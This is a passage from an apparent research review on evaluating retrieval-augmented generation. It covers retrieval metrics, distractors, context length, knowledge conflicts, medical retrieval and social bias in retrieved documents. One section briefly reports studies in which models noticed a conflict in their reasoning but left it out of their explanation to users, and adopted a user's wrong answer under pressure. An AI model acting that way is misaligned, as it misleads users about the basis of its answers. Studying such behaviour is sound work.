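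For each of the 12 combinations, they fitted this equation, where p is the probability of a correct answer:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × recall@200 + b₂ × nDCG@20

The coefficient for nDCG was positive in 11 combinations and statistically significant in three. The coefficient for recall was negative in most combinations but significant in only two. Kim and Lee conclude that retrieving too much overwhelms the model.

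Their design can't support that conclusion, because the model received 20 passages in every combination. Recall@200 also counts relevant passages ranked 21 to 200, which the model never received. If two questions have the same nDCG@20 but different recall@200, much of the difference in recall will come from those passages. The negative coefficients may reflect differences between the questions, or chance.

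Even the larger positive effects are modest. In one combination with GPT-4o, moving nDCG from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.16. But nDCG averaged only 0.14 to 0.23 in this study, so an improvement of 0.1 is more realistic. That would raise the odds by 18%, and accuracy from 13.8% to about 15.9%.

Comparing whole systems shows no consistent relationship between retrieval scores and answer quality either. GPT-4o got 13.8% of answers right with both the pipeline with the best nDCG and the one with the worst. EXAONE got 11.3% right with the best and 14.4% with the worst, yet it reached the expert's conclusion more often with the best. The judge gave inconsistent verdicts on about 60% of EXAONE's answers when the order of the two texts was swapped, so differences of a few points mean little.

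### Whether distractors still matter

Better retrievers can also return stronger distractors, because a retriever that is good at finding passages on the right subject will also find passages that nearly answer the question. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that dense retrievers returned at least one strong distractor in the top ten results for over 60% of questions. Retrievers with higher hit rates and precision also returned stronger distractors.

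One paper's conclusion that retrieved passages reduced accuracy on more than 60% of questions goes beyond what it measured. The paper counts a passage as a strong distractor if it misleads the model when shown alone, but such a passage may do no harm beside one that contains the answer. In the paper's tests, the retrievers that returned stronger distractors still led to better answers. With five passages in their original order, Qwen 7B scored 51% with BM25, 59% with BM25 and a reranker, 68% with a dense retriever, and 69% with a dense retriever and a reranker.

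In *Practical RAG Evaluation*, Dallaire (2025) hypothesizes that distractors often matter less for newer models with good prompts, but leaves testing this to future work. Because of this hypothesis, Dallaire's retrieval score does not penalize distractors. It measures how much of the best available evidence reached the prompt. Developers whose models are easily misled can report the share of poor passages separately.

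Trappolini and colleagues found little evidence that larger models resist distractors better. Replacing weak distractors with strong ones lowered the scores of Llama models by 5.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 7.2 at 8 billion and 6.8 at 70 billion. These models are all well behind current ones. The more recent GPT-5.6 still adopted some planted wrong answers in the *RAG-Stress* experiment described earlier, but planted errors are a harsher test than distractors, which merely lack the answer, so that result doesn't show whether current models resist distractors better.

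The disagreement matters less for UDCG than for a score with a fixed penalty, because UDCG measures how much passages distract the model that will write the answers. If that model reliably declines to answer from passages that lack the answer, both the distracting effects and the penalty will be close to zero.

Added passages may harm very small models even when retrieval is good. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), models with up to 3 billion parameters lost answers they already knew at about the same rate whether or not the passages contained the answer. Better retrieval would not have prevented these losses, so a retrieval score could not have predicted them.

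### Whether position matters

nDCG discounts lower-ranked passages because people read search results from the top and often stop early. A language model receives all the passages at once. Earlier studies found that models use information best at the beginning or end of the prompt and tend to miss it in the middle.

Cuconasu and colleagues reproduced this pattern when they moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors. Qwen 7B's accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. Strong distractors also lowered accuracy more at the beginning and end than in the middle.

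The effect largely disappeared with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in their original order, in reverse and in two orders designed to exploit the models' preferences. None was significantly better or worse than a random order for any of four models. They say this is because real results contain both relevant passages and strong distractors near the top, so an order that puts the relevant passages in a favoured position tends to do the same for the distractors. Small effects remain possible. With the best retriever, Qwen 7B scored 68.5% with the original order and 71.0% with a random one. The experiment covered only five passages at a time, so position could matter more in prompts with hundreds.

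If the order of passages has little effect on a model's answers, a score that rewards good order, such as nDCG, will change when the answers don't. This may explain the results of *Less is More for RAG* (2026), which tested ways of reordering and pruning passages on 2,724 questions and calls nDCG an unreliable guide to answer quality. The mismatch between nDCG and answer quality was greater when the model could receive up to five passages than when it received one. BM25 supplied only five candidates per question, so reranking determined which passage the model saw when there was room for one, but could change only their order when there was room for all five.

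## Relevant documents that make answers worse

Retrieval can make an answer worse when the search misses the evidence and the model relies on other retrieved text instead of what it knows. It can also make an answer worse when the search finds the evidence but the model still answers wrongly, and a better search doesn't help in that case.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only from retrieved text. Without documents, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team. When the search missed the relevant passage, it replied that it did not have enough information. Given true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. The search failed in the Kaepernick case, but the instruction stopped the model from using its own knowledge.

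An answer that depends on a piece of evidence usually becomes wrong when that evidence is missing. In the retriever comparison by Irankhah and Arif, 76 of the 79 answers that had been right became wrong when the newer retrievers lost the evidence. Most answers had already been wrong before the evidence was lost.

### Contexts that can support an answer

To separate these two kinds of failure, an evaluator has to know whether the context had enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition needs no reference answer, so a context that supports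 a false answer also counts as sufficient.

The researchers labeled 115 difficult cases by hand, 63 of them sufficient. The models declined to answer the cases not shown as right or wrong here:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
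| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% |

Most wrong answers came from insufficient contexts, but better retrieval alone would not have prevented the rest. The models are from 2024, and each case accounts for almost two percentage points.

On larger question sets, which a model labeled, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They had learned some answers in training and could guess others, such as answers to yes-or-no questions. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

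Retrieval also made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Overall accuracy improved, but some refusals became wrong answers. Accuracy doesn't measure that change because it scores both as zero.

Models can struggle to combine even ideal evidence. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the exact paragraphs each chemistry question was written from. The models did better, by up to 25.6 percentage points, when they searched for evidence step by step instead. The length of the evidence can't explain this, because a four-step question came with only about 750 tokens of it. However, the step-by-step method also gave the models more opportunities to reason, which may account for much of the gain.

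### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a long input lowers a model's performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted irrelevant text between the two. The problems covered mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), coding (HumanEval) and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question, and counted only exact copies as successful retrieval.

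With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same share as without filler. Its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank space, moved the blank space in front of the evidence so that the evidence and question stayed together, or hid the filler from the model while keeping the gap in position. These are Llama's losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

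| Filler | Adding numbers | Mathematics | Multiple choice | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Blank space | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Blank space before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Hidden filler | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

The paper summarizes its results as drops of 13.9% to 85%. These are percentage-point drops for the two small open models, Llama and Mistral-7B, with essays as filler. The range excludes Llama's losses of 5 to 12 points in mathematics. When Llama's accuracy fell by 85 points, it recited only 83% of the number lists exactly, so its retrieval was also imperfect.

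The experiment also probably doesn't isolate length. Hiding the filler hurt Llama more than showing it blank space, which suggests that the unnatural gap itself does damage. Blank space isn't neutral either, since it hurt a small model far more than ordinary text of the same length in Liu's padding experiment, described earlier. The results do establish that a model can recite evidence perfectly and still fail to use it.

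The three commercial models, tested only with blank space, mostly did much better. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7.0 points on any task and Gemini 2.0 at most 3.9, while Gemini's mathematics score rose by 6.2. A Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, falling to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its replies may therefore not have named an option. The paper also reports identical figures for Claude on coding and on adding numbers, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

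### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two prompts. The model first copies the relevant evidence out of the long input, then receives a new prompt with only that evidence and the question.

With 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so not all of the benefit comes from shortening the input. On two document question-answering tasks, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points. The method works only if the model copies the right passages. Du and colleagues did not report results for the open models on those tasks because those models' retrieval failures lowered the scores.

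Copying is less promising when the long input stays in the context. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, were less accurate on problems where their reasoning repeated more of the input. This is only a correlation, and models may copy more when a problem is difficult.

### Long inputs in newer models

Irrelevant text now appears to have little effect on the strongest models, on average. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four test sets. Accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4.

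Accuracy falls more on harder problems. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and by 4.0 to 9.8 points for four open models. On a set of science questions, Gemini's score did not change, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

All five models also wrote 14% to 51% less reasoning on the olympiad problems. To find out why, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of filler and in 21% when it contained none. The preceding reasoning was identical, so the filler made the model stop sooner, often instead of checking its answer.

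Neither study exactly repeats Du and colleagues' experiment, because both put the filler before the complete problem. In the closest earlier comparison, blank space before the evidence lowered Llama's and Mistral's scores by between 7 and 20 points at 30,000 tokens. The average drops in the newer studies are mostly smaller, but the filler, lengths and tasks differ.

Long documents that a model has to read remain a problem. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were less accurate on inputs longer than 16,000 tokens and made the least use of evidence in the middle. But the longer inputs came with different questions, so harder questions may explain some of the decline.

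The content and arrangement of the surrounding text can affect accuracy more than its length does. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models searched long word lists for a target sequence. Accuracy fell sharply when near-matches were scattered across the list, but not when the same near-matches were grouped near the target.

### Conflict with knowledge in the weights

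A relevant document can contradict what a model learned in training. If the document is newer and accurate, following it corrects the answer. But following an inaccurate document can make the model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly without it.

Current models usually follow a document that contradicts their own answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) had models answer a question and then showed them such a document. GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer 84.0% of the time and Claude 85.1%. Both followed the document more often when they had not answered first. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models adopted the document's answer in most cases on every dataset but one, though GPT and Claude models did so less often than the others.

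Users often can't tell that this has happened. In that study, models most often failed by adopting the document's answer without registering a conflict. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

Asking the model to compare the document with its own knowledge may not help. *FutureBench* (2026) gave o4-mini this instruction on 31 questions that the model could answer correctly without context. The model still gave the document's false answer 27 times and never mentioned its earlier answer. The questions were chosen from those on which another prompt had already misled the model, so this is not a typical failure rate.

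Tests with accurate documents do not show how a model handles such conflicts. In *RAGStress* (2026), which is separate from *RAG-Stress*, models differed by 44 percentage points without retrieval but by only 1.4 with clean documents. Corrupting the meaning of the documents overturned 25% to 72% of the answers that models had gotten right with clean ones, and several systems did worse than they had without documents.

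Documents can also contradict one another. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), word overlap with the reference answer fell by an average of 18.2% when models received the most contradictory medical documents instead of the most similar ones. Different phrasing can also lower word overlap, so this figure does not measure how many answers became wrong.

### Counting lost answers

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) counts changes in both directions. A model answered 6,000 questions and could then read up to two more paragraphs for each. The share of supporting paragraphs it had read rose from 84% to 91%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 54.0% to 56.2%. The paper's figures give this breakdown:

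| | Match after | No match after |
|---|---|---|
| Match before | 3,159 | 83 |
| No match before | 211 | 2,547 |

The model lost 83 answers even though it gained 128 overall. The two averages alone don't show this loss, because they would be the same for any number of lost answers from 0 to 2,630, as long as the model gained 128 more than it lost.

An evaluator therefore has to compare answers to the same question, and decide which questions and errors to count. The misleading rate used by Zhou and colleagues in *RAG-Stress* covers only questions that the model answers correctly without documents:

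Misleading rate = questions where the model adopts the planted wrong answer ÷ questions it answers correctly without documents

This excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, but it also misses correct answers that turn into refusals or different errors, which can make up most of the losses. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence while the user insisted on a wrong answer. gpt-oss answered 468 questions correctly without this pressure, but failed to answer 67 of them correctly with it. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of those 67 cases and declined to answer in 34.

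*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader standard. If a model answers correctly without documents, it must still do so whatever it retrieves. If it answers incorrectly without them, it must answer correctly when it retrieves a correct document and otherwise say the answer is unavailable. This standard penalizes a model that follows instructions to use only the documents, even if its developer wants that behavior.

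Models sometimes lose correct answers for reasons unrelated to what the documents say. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the facts in passages with fictitious ones, so that models could not answer from their weights. Of the questions that models answered correctly with the fictitious facts, they answered 2.5% to 11.9% incorrectly with the real ones. Knowledge in the weights may have interfered with reading the real passages, but random variation could also have caused some of these errors.

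Irrelevant text also causes losses that don't show up in averages. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question with made-up filler words added and 20 without. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a set of science questions, the filler raised average accuracy by 8.5 points. But on the 10% of questions it harmed most, accuracy fell by an average of 21.5 points, after subtracting the drop expected from chance. The questions harmed in one model had almost no relation to those harmed in another, so a developer can't identify them by testing a different model. More reasoning reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

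Some of the answers counted as lost after retrieval would have changed with any added text. Separating them from those lost because of the documents' content requires a placebo edit of equal length.

### Expert evaluation of medical retrieval

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) traced evidence from the search to the answer. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about 200 medical questions, half from patients and half in the style of licensing exams. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The experts checked the retrieved passages and the answers against 1,924 facts that good answers needed to include.

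Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. Together, the passages contained 40.7% of the required facts. The models also selected poorly from these passages. Fewer than half of the ones they cited were relevant, and GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, compared with 27.4% for Llama.

Experts rated 68.0% of GPT-4o's responses factual without retrieval and 62.0% with it. For Llama, the share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts agreed only moderately on factuality, and GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 of 200 responses. One Llama answer about whether poison ivy is contagious included material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

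Kim and colleagues also compared how many required facts appeared in the answers, depending on what happened to the evidence:

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o without → with retrieval | Llama without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

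In the last row, retrieval failed, and models left out facts that they had included unaided. The middle row looks like a failure despite good retrieval, but it doesn't prove that models left out facts because they ignored a passage. A model that leaves out a fact has no reason to cite its source, so sorting answers by citation partly sorts them by whether they include the fact.

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both stages by having the model rewrite the search query and filtering out passages that seemed irrelevant. Compared with answering without documents, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points from ordinary retrieval and 6.6 from the improved version across five sets of medical questions. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points with ordinary retrieval and 1.0 with the improved version, though the 1.0-point loss is small enough to be due to chance. These questions mostly test established medical knowledge,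 which a strong model has often already learned. The results may not apply to new guidelines or a patient's own records, which a model can get only through retrieval.

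## Retrieval and biased or unsafe answers

A retrieved document can bias a system without making any single answer wrong. If users ask for a famous athlete, thousands of names are correct, but a system that nearly always names men is biased, so researchers look for patterns across many questions. Text about social groups in a system prompt or in stored details about a user can also affect answers.

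### Four kinds of bias

Many studies of stereotyped answers use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say who the secretary was. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". For ambiguous questions like this one:

Stereotype score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all questions

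A model that gives 20 stereotyped answers, 10 counter-stereotyped ones and 70 "unknowns" scores 10. A model can score zero either by always answering "unknown" or by giving stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers equally often.

A system can also be more accurate on questions about some groups than others. Researchers often report this as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Unequal exposure is a difference in the share of retrieved documents that belong to each group.

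Lastly, a system can prefer one side when both answers are acceptable, such as a liberal or a conservative view:

Preference = (answers favoring side 1 − answers favoring side 2) ÷ all questions

Models can also prefer certain sources. *Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) describes an earlier study in which telling models whether a human or an AI wrote each document biased them toward the human-written ones.

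### Why relevance scores miss bias

A relevance grade records whether a document bears on the question, not which group it concerns or which position it supports. Averaging the grades over all questions also hides differences between groups. An evaluator with group labels could calculate exposure or recall for each group from the same search results, but would not know how the model uses the documents.

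An experiment by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, shows how much a relevance score can miss. They asked which of two Wikipedia articles was relevant to a topic, one about a man and one about a woman. Both were relevant, so the model could correctly name either article or both. They gave it the same two documents in each order:

| Order | Correct answers | Preference for the woman's article |
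|---|---|---|
| Man's article first | 96.4% | −13.3 points |
| Woman's article first | 96.8% | −0.9 points |

Precision, recall and nDCG are the same in both rows because swapping two equally relevant documents changes none of them. The experiment isolates document order as the cause of the difference. Putting the woman's article first removed the gap instead of reversing it, so something besides order probably also biased the system toward men.

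Most of the paper compares whole systems, which differ in when they search and how they condense the results. Wu and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that accuracy and fairness trade off against each other, but the comparisons can't show which difference between the systems causes the trade-off. In the order experiment, the fairer order was also slightly more accurate.

The paper tests retrieval directly once, by having the same model answer with and without five retrieved documents. The gender preference barely changed, from −1.5 to −2.2 points. The geographic preference reversed, from 11.9 points for non-European articles to 2.9 points for European articles.

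### Documents that state stereotypes

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested what happens when the documents themselves are biased. They collected 64,142 sentences in pairs, each consisting of a stereotype and its reverse, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men. Sixteen models answered BBQ's gender questions without documents, and then with ten sentences retrieved from the stereotypes, from their reversals, or from both together. These are the stereotype scores of five models on ambiguous questions:

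| Model | No documents | Stereotypes | Both | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Stereotypes raised the score in all 16 models, by an average of 8.4 points, even though the prompt warned that the sentences might contain stereotypes. One model correctly answered that it couldn't tell whether a boy or a girl was worse at math, but chose the girl after reading that boys are better at math.

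The mixed collection raised the score in eight models and lowered it in the other eight. Retrieval did not consistently increase stereotyping, and the content of the documents mattered more than retrieval itself. Comparing stereotypes with reversals isolates the effect of content well, because the sentences have the same form and similar length. The effect was much smaller when the question itself contained the answer. Few real documents state a stereotype as bluntly as these sentences, so the scores probably overstate the effect of an ordinary search.

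Relevance scores would not have revealed the difference. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved ten of the reversed sentences instead of three, the sentences' average similarity to the question fell only from 0.846 to 0.835. But their average slant, which GPT-4o rated on a scale from −3 to 3, nearly doubled, from −0.20 to −0.38.

The share of stereotypes in the search results did not reliably predict the model's score either. With the mixed collection, stereotypes made up 46% of BM25's results and 59% of those from Contriever, a dense retriever. Yet GPT-3.5 scored 17.4 with BM25 and 9.8 with Contriever. A count gives every sentence equal weight, although some may influence the model more than others.

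Biased documents about one subject can also affect answers about another. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about nationality using a collection that had no nationality category, and 68% of the retrieved sentences concerned race. The model's stereotype score still rose from 17.8 to 24.1. Removing documents about one kind of bias may therefore not keep that bias out of the answers.

The earlier paper *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of biased documents from zero to 100% for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. A share of 20% was enough to produce biased answers, and fairness generally declined as the share rose. In one task, models predicted whether students had high or low reading scores. The biased documents gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one.

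### Ordinary documents

Hu and colleagues also found that retrieval increased bias even when none of the documents were biased. All four models became less fair on the student records, and the GPT models became less fair in most of the categories tested on other tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that documents make models more confident, so the models answer "I do not know" less often and guess more.

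How the unbiased documents were built may explain part of this result. For BBQ, they were stories that reveal the answer, followed by the correct answer. These show the model questions with definite answers, which could discourage it from replying "unknown". A collection of accurate stories can also still contain stereotypes, because in some BBQ stories the stereotyped answer is correct, as when a resident reports that the drugs are in the poor part of town.

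Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found the opposite with ordinary text. They gave Llama-3-8B five passages of up to 250 words from Wikipedia or from a large collection of web pages, and measured its bias on a combination of three stereotype tests:

| | No documents | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

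Retrieval lowered the score when the model answered directly, but raised it when the model reasoned first. Reasoning without documents made almost no difference, so the increase came from combining retrieval with reasoning.

Parihar and Cheng attribute the reduction to the variety of the retrieved text. But two very different collections had almost the same effect, as we would also expect if any added text lowered the score. A placebo that adds random passages could distinguish these explanations. Parihar and Cheng also ran each condition only once, so some of the smaller differences between categories may be noise.

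*The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often made models with up to about 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B, less fair. The studies used different documents and bias measures, so their results can conflict even for the same model. Size alone does not reliably protect a model, since stereotypes had a large effect on Qwen2.5-72B in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

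### Unequal gains in accuracy

Dehghan and McDonald tested whether retrieval helps some groups of questions more than others. They had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, write Wikipedia articles from titles and titles from articles, with and without ten retrieved documents. They grouped the questions by features such as the subject's popularity, and scored the output by its word overlap with the original.

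Average scores rose for both tasks, but the benefits were uneven. For articles about geography, the gap between Gemma's best and worst popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to between 16.8 and 20.8 with it, depending on the retriever. When Gemma wrote titles instead, the gap shrank from 24.8 points to between 9.6 and 13.9.

Some of the widening may be noise. There were only 144 geography questions, or about 36 per group, and a gap between the highest and lowest of four averages can't be negative. Dehghan and McDonald also grouped the articles by the first letter of the title, which should matter little, so this comparison is almost a placebo test. The gap between those groups grew from 4.0 points to between 8.9 and 12.4. The change for popularity was larger, but some of it may not reflect unequal treatment of popular and obscure subjects.

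To explain the gaps, they measured three things for each group:

- **Exposure:** the group's share of the retrieved documents.
- **Utility:** how much each document improves the output when the model sees it alone, with any harm counted as zero.
- **Attribution:** how often a second model judges that a document supports the output.

The first score depends on the retriever, the second on how the retriever and the answering model work together, and the third is meant to show which documents the answering model used. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell as a group's accuracy rose.

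These correlations can't identify a cause. Each compares only four groups, and two unrelated measures have a 1 in 12 chance of ranking four groups in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order. Attribution here, like groundedness, measures agreement rather than influence. Comparing answers with and without documents does isolate the effect of retrieval, but the explanation in terms of exposure, utility and attribution remains untested.

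### From the retriever to the answer

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, tested the retriever's role directly. They changed the embedder, the part of a dense retriever that converts text into numbers, and kept the answering model and document collection fixed. Their questions had acceptable answers on both sides, such as male and female athletes, and the model received one document for each question. They describe the result with this equation:

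System bias = s × retriever bias + model bias + e

All three biases use the preference scale, where −1 means entirely male or liberal and +1 means entirely female or conservative. Retriever bias is the average slant of the retrieved documents, and model bias is the slant of the model's answers without documents. The sensitivity, s, is the change in the system's bias per unit change in the retriever's bias. The last term, e, covers other effects of adding a document.

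For Llama 3.1 8B with the original retriever, they measured:

| | Model alone | Retrieved documents | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.52 | −0.25 | −0.62 |
| Politics | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.50 |

The system leaned further toward men than either component did. Adding liberal-leaning documents made the model's political answers less liberal. The equation fits the political result only if e is at least 0.35, which is far from negligible. Knowing each component's bias was therefore not enough to predict the system's bias.

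Changing the retriever had a much more predictable effect. Kim and colleagues trained 120 versions of the embedder with different slants. For each subject, they connected 20 of these to each of six models. System bias rose roughly in a straight line with retriever bias, more steeply for gender than for politics. This is good evidence that the retriever caused the change, although retraining can also alter the relevance of its results. Light retraining reversed the slant with little loss of accuracy on a small question-answering test.

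The equation also explains why a neutral retriever may leave the system biased. For a system bias of zero:

Required retriever bias = −(model bias + e) ÷ s

Suppose model bias and e add up to −0.4, and s is 0.5. With a neutral retriever, the system's bias is −0.4, and a retriever with a bias of +0.8 brings it to zero. If s were only 0.3, the retriever would need a bias of +1.33, which is outside the scale, so no retriever could fully offset the model's bias. In most of the experiments, the retriever that balanced the system leaned the opposite way from the model. An embedder with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a model with 405 billion.

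### Choosing documents to balance the answers

In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to several documents and controlled their slant without retraining the retriever. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on political questions and on questions such as whether Plato or Susanne Langer was an influential philosopher.

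Their results without any balancing show that retrieval can move different biases in opposite directions:

| Model | Politics, no documents → one | Gender, no documents → one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 → −0.30 | −0.07 → −0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 → −0.32 | −0.26 → −0.79 |

The political collection contained equal numbers of liberal and conservative documents, but the biographies used for the gender questions were mostly of men. The retriever's results were even more skewed toward men than the collection was, with a bias of −0.80, and both models' answers had about the same bias.

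Zhao and colleagues then set the probability that the document in each position came from one side or the other. They ran many combinations and fitted this equation, where Eₚ is the average slant at position p:

System bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

Each weight w measures how strongly the slant at that position affects the answers, and b is the bias that remains when the documents are balanced. For politics, the equation explained 90% to 99% of the variation in combinations that were not used to fit it. It did worse on some gender tests, explaining only 40% for Gemma with five documents.

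The reranking method FARO uses the equation to find the most relevant documents whose predicted system bias is within 0.1 of zero. With these documents, the actual bias was within that range in 17 of 24 tests. With five political documents, Llama's bias moved from −0.25 to 0.04, while relevance stayed at 0.999 on a scale where 1 is the best possible selection. Relevance fell further on most of the gender tests, to as low as 0.83, because there were fewer suitable biographies of women.

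This shows that the answers can be balanced with little loss of relevance. It does not show how balancing affects answer quality, because the questions had no single correct answer. The order experiment by Wu and colleagues is more direct evidence that a fairer ranking does not necessarily make answers worse, but it covers only cases where both documents are relevant.

### Fewer refusals

Zhao and colleagues also found that models declined to answer much less often when they had a document:

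| Model | Politics, no documents → one | Gender, no documents → one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 89% → 15.5% | 96.8% → 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% → 0% | 100% → 0.9% |

The bias scores count a refusal as zero, so a model's score can get worse only because it answers more questions. This happened to Gemma, whose political bias score went from −0.10 to −0.165 when it received a document, even though its answers became much more balanced. Without documents it answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and the score implies that 21 of those answers were liberal. With a document it answered 169, of which 101 were liberal.

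The prompt's instruction to choose an answer "based on the context" may also explain some of the refusals. If Zhao and colleagues kept this instruction when there was no context, refusing was a reasonable response.

Wu and colleagues found a similar shift when neither of the two articles was relevant. Llama-3-8B correctly answered "neither" 52% of the time without documents but only 22% with them, so retrieval made it more likely to choose a wrong article.

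None of these questions was a harmful request, so the results don't show that retrieval makes models comply with such requests. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing unsafe output with a task in which models continued a conversation after retrieving dialogues that an automatic classifier had rated as very unlikely to be toxic. Across this task and BBQ, the GPT models' answers were more toxic or more biased in most categories than without retrieval. Screening each document for harmful content therefore does not guarantee that answers will be as safe as those given without retrieval.

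## Documents that steer a search agent

A search agent is a model that runs several searches, using each result to choose the next. A document can change the agent's later searches, and so change its answer, even if the document doesn't contain that answer.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that was asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent's first search returned a passage naming Linda Lingle as the governor from 2002 to 2010. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a model given only the question and this passage couldn't answer. But the agent used Lingle's name in its next query, and that search found her party.

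A method that scores each document on its own, such as eRAG, would give the passage about Lingle no credit. Recall could credit it, but only if annotators had marked every passage needed to reach the answer, not just the one that states it.

### Deleting a passage and replaying the run

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how common such passages are by running an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The agent could search Wikipedia up to four times. For each query, BM25 found 50 passages, a second model reranked them, and the agent read the top ten.

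They then deleted one passage the agent had read, kept everything before that point fixed, and let the agent continue with the other nine. They repeated this for every passage at every step. A deletion here can change the answer, as in the single-answer ablations described earlier, but it can also change the next query, its results and the number of searches.

They recorded three differences, each of which is positive if the passage helped:

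Answer change = F1 in the original run − F1 in the replay

Query change = nDCG@10 of the next query in the original run − nDCG@10 of the next query in the replay

Turn change = turns in the replay − turns in the original run

The first two ranged from −1 to 1, and the third from −2 to 3. They rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and added them up. A passage whose deletion changes nothing therefore scores:

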